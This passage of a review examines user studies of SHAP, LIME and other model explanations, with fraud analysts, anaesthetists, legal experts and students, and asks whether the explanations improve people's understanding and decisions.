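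Personalised models made no measurable difference to the quality of people's work. Each participant wrote five insights for a manager, and the researchers scored each insight out of 6 for being specific, using the business context and combining several variables. The average score was 1.82 with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones. Usefulness ratings were also almost identical, at 5.97 and 5.98 out of 7. Most of the insights simply described the plots, and the scores didn't directly measure whether participants understood the model.

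### Reactions from legal experts and tool users

Even in a small study, people who know what an explanation is for can identify what it lacks. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal academics and practitioners several explanations of a bank's automated credit decisions, including SHAP charts and contrastive explanations, which point to similar cases with a different outcome. The researchers analysed nine questionnaires and six interviews, and found that the experts considered the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

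The researchers examined whether such explanations satisfy the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Where the regulation allows fully automated decisions with serious effects, it gives people the right to contest them. The results were mixed, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied. The experts' judgements depended largely on whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights. Official guidance suggests telling applicants which categories of data the lender used, why those data are relevant and how they affected the decision. A SHAP chart can show the features and their points, but not why the lender considers a feature relevant.

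These expert opinions identify missing information but can't show how many applicants would misunderstand a chart. A comprehension test could put an error in a fictional applicant's record and ask people to find it and say what they would contest.

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested a tool that lets people train and explain models without programming. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used it to produce and interpret three kinds of explanation:

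| Task | Participants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Open the explanation page | 100% |
| Permutation importance | 100% |
| Partial dependence | 90% |
| KernelSHAP for one prediction | 80% |
| Compare all three | 90% |

This shows that most people could operate the tool. Participants also gave the explanations a median rating of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, though a novice's rating is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who more often found the explanations incomplete, but with 20 participants the difference could be due to chance.

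Abarca and colleagues also report that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the system was predictable. The study can't support this claim, because it had no group without explanations and its trust questionnaire had low internal consistency. Its results are useful for fixing the interface, and the lower score for KernelSHAP suggests starting with how its explanations are presented.

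### Adding written explanations

A written explanation might help people who can't read a SHAP chart. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a Python package that sends SHAP values and charts to one of OpenAI's language models, which describes them in words. The developer can supply each feature's plain name, unit and meaning, as well as the model's purpose, the output language and the reader's level of expertise.

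They tried it on an XGBoost model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how understandable they found the explanations, from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Charts with a general description | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Charts with a description adapted to the context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The laypeople's ratings more than doubled but ended only slightly above the middle of the scale. Some of them valued having the text in their own language. The doctors' ratings rose less, and they wanted shorter text. The study had seven participants and asked them no questions about the model, so the results justify a proper test but don't show that people understood more.

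The text also adds claims that the SHAP values don't contain. For one patient, the text described a high level of the enzyme GGT as pushing the prediction towards liver disease, "possibly due to alcohol use". The classifier had no information about alcohol, and the language model added this from general medical knowledge. A lay reader can't tell which parts of the text describe the classifier. Given Xuan and colleagues' results, researchers should expect readers to confuse the added medical knowledge with what the classifier did, and should test for this with questions that the SHAP values can't answer.

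During development, the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own. In the loan example, the same mistake would mean telling an applicant who scored 6 that their score was 2. To prevent this, Dwiyanti and colleagues defined the symbols for both values in the instructions. A developer can also fill in such numbers with ordinary code, which gives the language model fewer chances to make a mistake.

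### Choosing more understandable features

Clear wording helps little if the explanation mentions a feature the reader has never heard of. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried to solve this before training the model. They asked people to rate their understanding of each feature in two datasets, one on customers leaving a telephone company and one on whether a patient smokes. Each feature got about 30 ratings.

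For each dataset, the researchers trained two random forests with five features each. One used the five most informative. For the other, they took the eight or nine most informative and kept the five that people understood best. In the smoking data, this replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine with age and weight. A short program then turned the TreeSHAP values into sentences stating which of the customer's or patient's features supported the prediction and which counted against it.

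Choosing understandable features barely changed accuracy. On the smoking data, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of smokers and non-smokers that the forest classifies correctly) was 75.5% with understandable features and 75.4% without them. Forests with all 24 features averaged 83.1%, so most of the loss came from limiting the explanation to five features. A team that keeps more features for accuracy would still have to explain the obscure ones.

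The researchers evaluated the sentences in two ways, using different participants:

| Test | Participants | Telephone data | Smoking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each explanation from 10 to 50 | 59 | 1.03 points higher with understandable features, not significant | 0.08 points higher, not significant |
| Choosing the one they understood better | 60 | 61.7% of choices went to understandable features | 66.7% of choices went to them |

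The tests disagree partly because people use rating scales differently. In the smoking data, about 80% of the variation in ratings came from some people scoring everything higher than others did. Asking people to choose directly avoids that problem and can detect a smaller difference, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

Neither test measured comprehension. Someone may prefer a sentence about weight to one about an enzyme because weight is more familiar, yet be unable to say how the forest uses weight. Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring objective comprehension in future work. In the telephone company example, this would take only a few extra questions, such as whether the forest would still predict that a customer will leave if they moved from a monthly contract to a yearly one.

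## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

People can understand a model and still make poor decisions with its help, as the apartment-price experiments showed. A team that wants explanations to improve lending, medical or fraud decisions therefore has to test the decisions themselves, using past cases with known outcomes.

### Separating the explanation from the score

Someone who sees an explanation nearly always sees the model's score too, and the score alone can change a decision. A three-stage design separates their effects. People review comparable sets of cases with:

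1. the case data only
2. the data and the model's score
3. the data, the score and an explanation

The change from stage 1 to stage 2 is the effect of the score, and the change from stage 2 to stage 3 is the effect of the explanation. Suppose loan officers judge 60% of applications correctly from the data, 70% with the score, and 70% with the score and a SHAP chart. Without the second stage, researchers would attribute the score's 10-point gain to the chart.

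Researchers should assign cases to stages at random, so that no stage gets the easier ones. They should also vary the order of the stages if possible, because people improve with practice. A placebo explanation, made of randomly chosen features, shows whether any extra panel on the screen would have had the same effect.

Overall accuracy can hide automation bias. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, officers follow it on 72 of those 80 and on 10 of the 20 it gets wrong, so they make 82 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow it on 78 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. They still make 82 correct decisions, but they accept six more of the model's mistakes. A study should therefore report how often people follow the model when it is wrong.

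### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran all three stages with three professional fraud analysts. The retailer's system scored each payment with a type of random forest and sent the uncertain ones to the analysts. The experiment used 1,300 of these uncertain payments, half of them fraudulent. In the third stage, the analysts also saw the six features with the largest contributions according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which uses the path method. All three explanations had the same layout.

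| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

Decisions were most accurate but slowest with data alone. Adding the model's score saved 15 seconds per payment but lowered accuracy by 11 points, to about chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score was a poor guide because the model was unsure about these payments. Adding explanations raised accuracy again by 5.5 to 8.7 points.

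The evidence for that recovery is weak. The researchers used a 10% significance level, looser than the usual 5%, and even then only the drop in accuracy was significant (p = 0.08), not the gain from explanations. They had planned the third stage to detect differences of 15 points. The 95% interval for SHAP's gain, calculated from the table, runs from about zero to 18 points, so explanations may have helped a lot or not at all. The explanation stage also came last, when the analysts had the most practice, which may account for some of the gain.

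The analysts were less likely to credit LIME than SHAP or TreeInterpreter with helping them decide faster. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of the explanations, so the analysts kept seeing much the same list.

### Repeating the test with the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments the analysts hadn't seen. They changed the following:

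| | 2021 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent payments | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy, fraud caught and false alarms | Dollar regret |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, and irrelevant facts |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanation | The same in every condition |
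| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

Dollar regret is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring in. The researchers based its weights on transaction data and conversations with the analysts. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, to account for penalties and the additional fraud it attracts. Approving a legitimate payment earns four times its value, because a satisfied customer returns. Blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value, since the customer may pay another way and usually comes back.

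Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100, three of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 17 × $400 = $6,800. Approving everything is right 85% of the time but loses $900, a regret of 13%. Catching all three frauds while blocking four legitimate payments is right only 80% of the time, but it loses $320, a regret of 5%. The analyst who does nothing useful therefore has the higher accuracy. In the real experiment, approving everything would have beaten the analysts' accuracy in every condition:

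| Information shown | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
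| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score cut the analysts' average time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer payments, since each escalation carries a 10-minute penalty. The score also raised accuracy by almost 6 points, but the reduction in dollar regret was too small to be significant. Most of the accuracy gain came from blocking fewer legitimate payments, and blocking one is the less expensive kind of mistake.

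Explanations made no significant difference to dollar regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. Decisions took 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. The share of fraud caught fell by about 10 percentage points with each method, but this could be chance, since each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments.

The placebo explanations included irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. The analysts rated this information much lower than the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. The order of the conditions complicates the comparison, because TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore the panel.

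*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same experiment, also reports confidence by method. The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score. With explanations, they were sure of 27% using TreeSHAP, 33% using TreeInterpreter and 36% using LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Analysts using LIME were sure of their decisions most often but also had the highest dollar regret, although the differences in regret were not significant.

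The researchers present their results as a dramatic reversal of the 2021 study, which they say found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues' own tests in that study showed no significant gain, so neither study found a reliable improvement from explanations. The effect of the score did reverse, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first study to raising it by 6 in the second. One possible reason is that analysts used to seeing mostly legitimate payments did badly when half were fraudulent.

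In the interviews, the analysts asked for explanations that relate the highlighted features to past decisions, and for a screen that directs them to the relevant data. The TreeSHAP panel instead added to what they had to read.

### Eight versions of Shapley values

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked whether the choice between versions of Shapley values matters to the people who use them. Their 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews across five datasets covering fraud, maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Each review with an explanation showed the score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences based on them. Participants saw different versions in random order, as well as some cases without an explanation.

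The table reports odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from reviews without an explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations. The last column concerns the calculation and is explained below.

| How the version fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top feature correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases similar to this one (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
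| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Real cases, ignoring known values (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |

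No version significantly changed accuracy, but the first three substantially raised confidence. The conditional version's odds ratio of 1.58 means that if half of the decisions without an explanation reached a given level of confidence, about 61% would reach it with that version. Median review times were 0% to 16% longer with explanations.

The study's results are harder to apply to tree ensembles because half of its models were logistic regressions, and the results pool these with LightGBM. The Shapley values were also approximations, because the researchers trained neural networks to produce them quickly. The last column shows how often a network's top feature matched the one from a slower KernelSHAP calculation. For the conditional version, the two differed in more than a third of cases. The two versions that raised confidence most also had the least accurate approximations. This makes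 the extra confidence more worrying, but it also means that the study didn't test the effect of exact conditional values.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. The inference is reasonable, but the published results don't show whether explanations made participants follow wrong scores more often. Participants were much less accurate when the model's error was large, but this could happen if they followed the score regardless of the explanation. The accuracy results are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the conditional version runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate gain or loss remains possible.

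The standard quality metrics, including deletion tests and sensitivity to small changes, didn't predict higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual advice to keep explanations short. Developers can still use these metrics to look for faults in an explanation method.

### Anaesthetists and the missing comparison

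The most impressive favourable result comes from surgery. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on records of about 53,000 procedures from two hospitals. The model predicts hypoxaemia, which they defined as blood oxygen saturation of 92% or lower. Its display shows the risk and the features that raise or lower it, such as a high body mass index or a drop in the volume of each breath.

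Five practising anaesthetists watched replays of recorded data and estimated the risk, either for a whole procedure before it started or for the next five minutes. Each had the model's help on about half of the cases, so nobody judged the same case twice.

| Task | Cases | Anaesthetists alone (AUC) | With score and explanation (AUC) | Model alone (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk during the whole procedure | 198 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
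| Risk in the next five minutes | 523 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement was large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for both tasks). The researchers estimated that if anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of hypoxaemia events, they could anticipate 30% with the system.

But nobody saw the score without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the study provides no evidence about what the explanations added. The last column of the table strengthens their objection. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanations and copied the model's risk would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the group did with help. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors moved away from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The study can't show whether the explanations persuaded doctors to trust a good model or gave them reasons to second-guess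 it.

The doctors also only watched replays, so the study measured how well they predicted hypoxaemia, not whether they prevented it. Nearly a decade later, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 and found that models of this kind were still rarely used at the bedside, though SHAP had become the dominant way to explain them.

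### Students reviewing alerts

An alert is a positive prediction that a person has to confirm or dismiss. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether TreeSHAP helps people make that decision when they can already see the model's score. Most of the 159 participants were students.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts from a random forest that predicted high incomes from five features. They judged each alert with the score alone, then again with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the chart and 61% after. Weerts and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which showed that any difference was smaller than 5 percentage points, a stronger result than finding no significant difference. Participants' ratings of mental effort, which came from a separate set of alerts, were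 also equivalent with and without the chart. However, people tend to stick with a first answer, so the design may understate the chart's effect on someone who sees it and the score together from the start.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing the chart from the start. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, worked with a random forest that predicted school mathematics grades from 13 features. Charts again made no significant difference to accuracy, but the interval ranged from halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

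The charts did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. Something similar happened in five of the 14 cases. SHAP can therefore direct attention to a feature without improving the resulting decision. Apart from the case data, participants in the first experiment relied mainly on the score. This worried the researchers because such scores often don't match the true frequencies.

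### Results from other kinds of task

Other experiments mostly found similar results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), showing people a model's prediction raised their accuracy on two real datasets, but adding an explanation had no significant effect. The researchers ruled out a lack of statistical power as the reason. Paterakis and colleagues describe a study in which people and AI together outperformed the AI alone, but explanations helped no more than showing the model's confidence. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reviews studies with more mixed results. Some found that explanations improved team performance or reduced over-reliance, and others found no effect.

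*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this pattern arises because explanations improve decisions only when they let people check the model's answer efficiently. A SHAP chart rarely lets them do this. It may show that high debt added 1.5 points to an applicant's score, but that doesn't help a loan officer check whether the applicant will default. An explanation that pointed to a suspicious entry in the payment record would be more useful, because the officer could look it up.

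An explanation can also fail because it repeats what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deception, but explanations did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that readers couldn't see for themselves. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss. Fraud analysts may be more like the people judging positive and negative texts, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the retailer's model picks up the same signals as the analysts do.

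### How much small studies can show

Few researchers test whether explanations improve decisions. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers that found a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The search relied on keywords and may have missed some, but the true share is probably still tiny.

The studies with experts are small because experts are scarce. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 82% to 87% with 80% power takes about 820 reviews per condition, and the second fraud study had 500. That study found no benefit, which rules out a large gain in accuracy but not a gain of a few points. A gain that small could still be worth a lot of money to a big retailer.

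The three analysts also can't represent fraud analysts in general, however many reviews they complete. One was much faster than the other two. Both studies showed the stages in a fixed order, so practice could affect every comparison. The two studies aren't independent evidence, since they share their analysts, their retailer and much of their research team. Their agreement with the students' results is more informative because almost everything else was different.

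Feedback might also change the result by teaching analysts when an explanation is useful. The analysts pointed out that they regularly get feedback on their mistakes in their normal work, but the experiment gave them none. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, found only ten studies that gave people feedback during the main task, and most of these involved images or text. A longer trial could give each analyst feedback on their results after a training period and measure only the decisions made afterwards.

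### When accuracy is the wrong measure

Amarasinghe and colleagues list five uses for explanations. They can help developers find errors, managers decide whether to deploy a model, front-line staff decide whether to follow a score, staff choose between possible actions, and affected people challenge a decision. The fraud studies tested only the third use, helping front-line staff decide whether to follow a score. A poor result for that use is weak evidence about the other four, and each of those needs its own measure.

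Suppose the lender declines scores above 5, and its records wrongly show missed payments for an applicant with high debt and a short history. The applicant's score is 6 but should be 4. A loan officer who sees the same wrong record will probably confirm the refusal with or without a SHAP chart, so measuring the officer's accuracy would show no benefit. But the applicant knows they never missed a payment, and can see what to dispute if the chart lists missed payments. The right measures are how many wrong refusals applicants get overturned and how many groundless appeals they make.

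Explanations for this purpose have to be faithful even if they don't affect the officer's accuracy. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) warns that plausible but inaccurate attributions can do harm when people use them to contest decisions, audit fairness or meet disclosure rules. If the chart had given a short history as the reason instead, the applicant would have had nothing to correct. For an audit, the measure is how many faults the auditor finds with and without explanations. For the anaesthetists, it would be whether they chose a better action, such as correcting a patient's breathing volume sooner.

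A lender can send an explanation to a declined applicant and give its auditors access to the attributions without showing a chart to every loan officer. It needs to show officers the chart only if its own trial shows that the chart improves their decisions.
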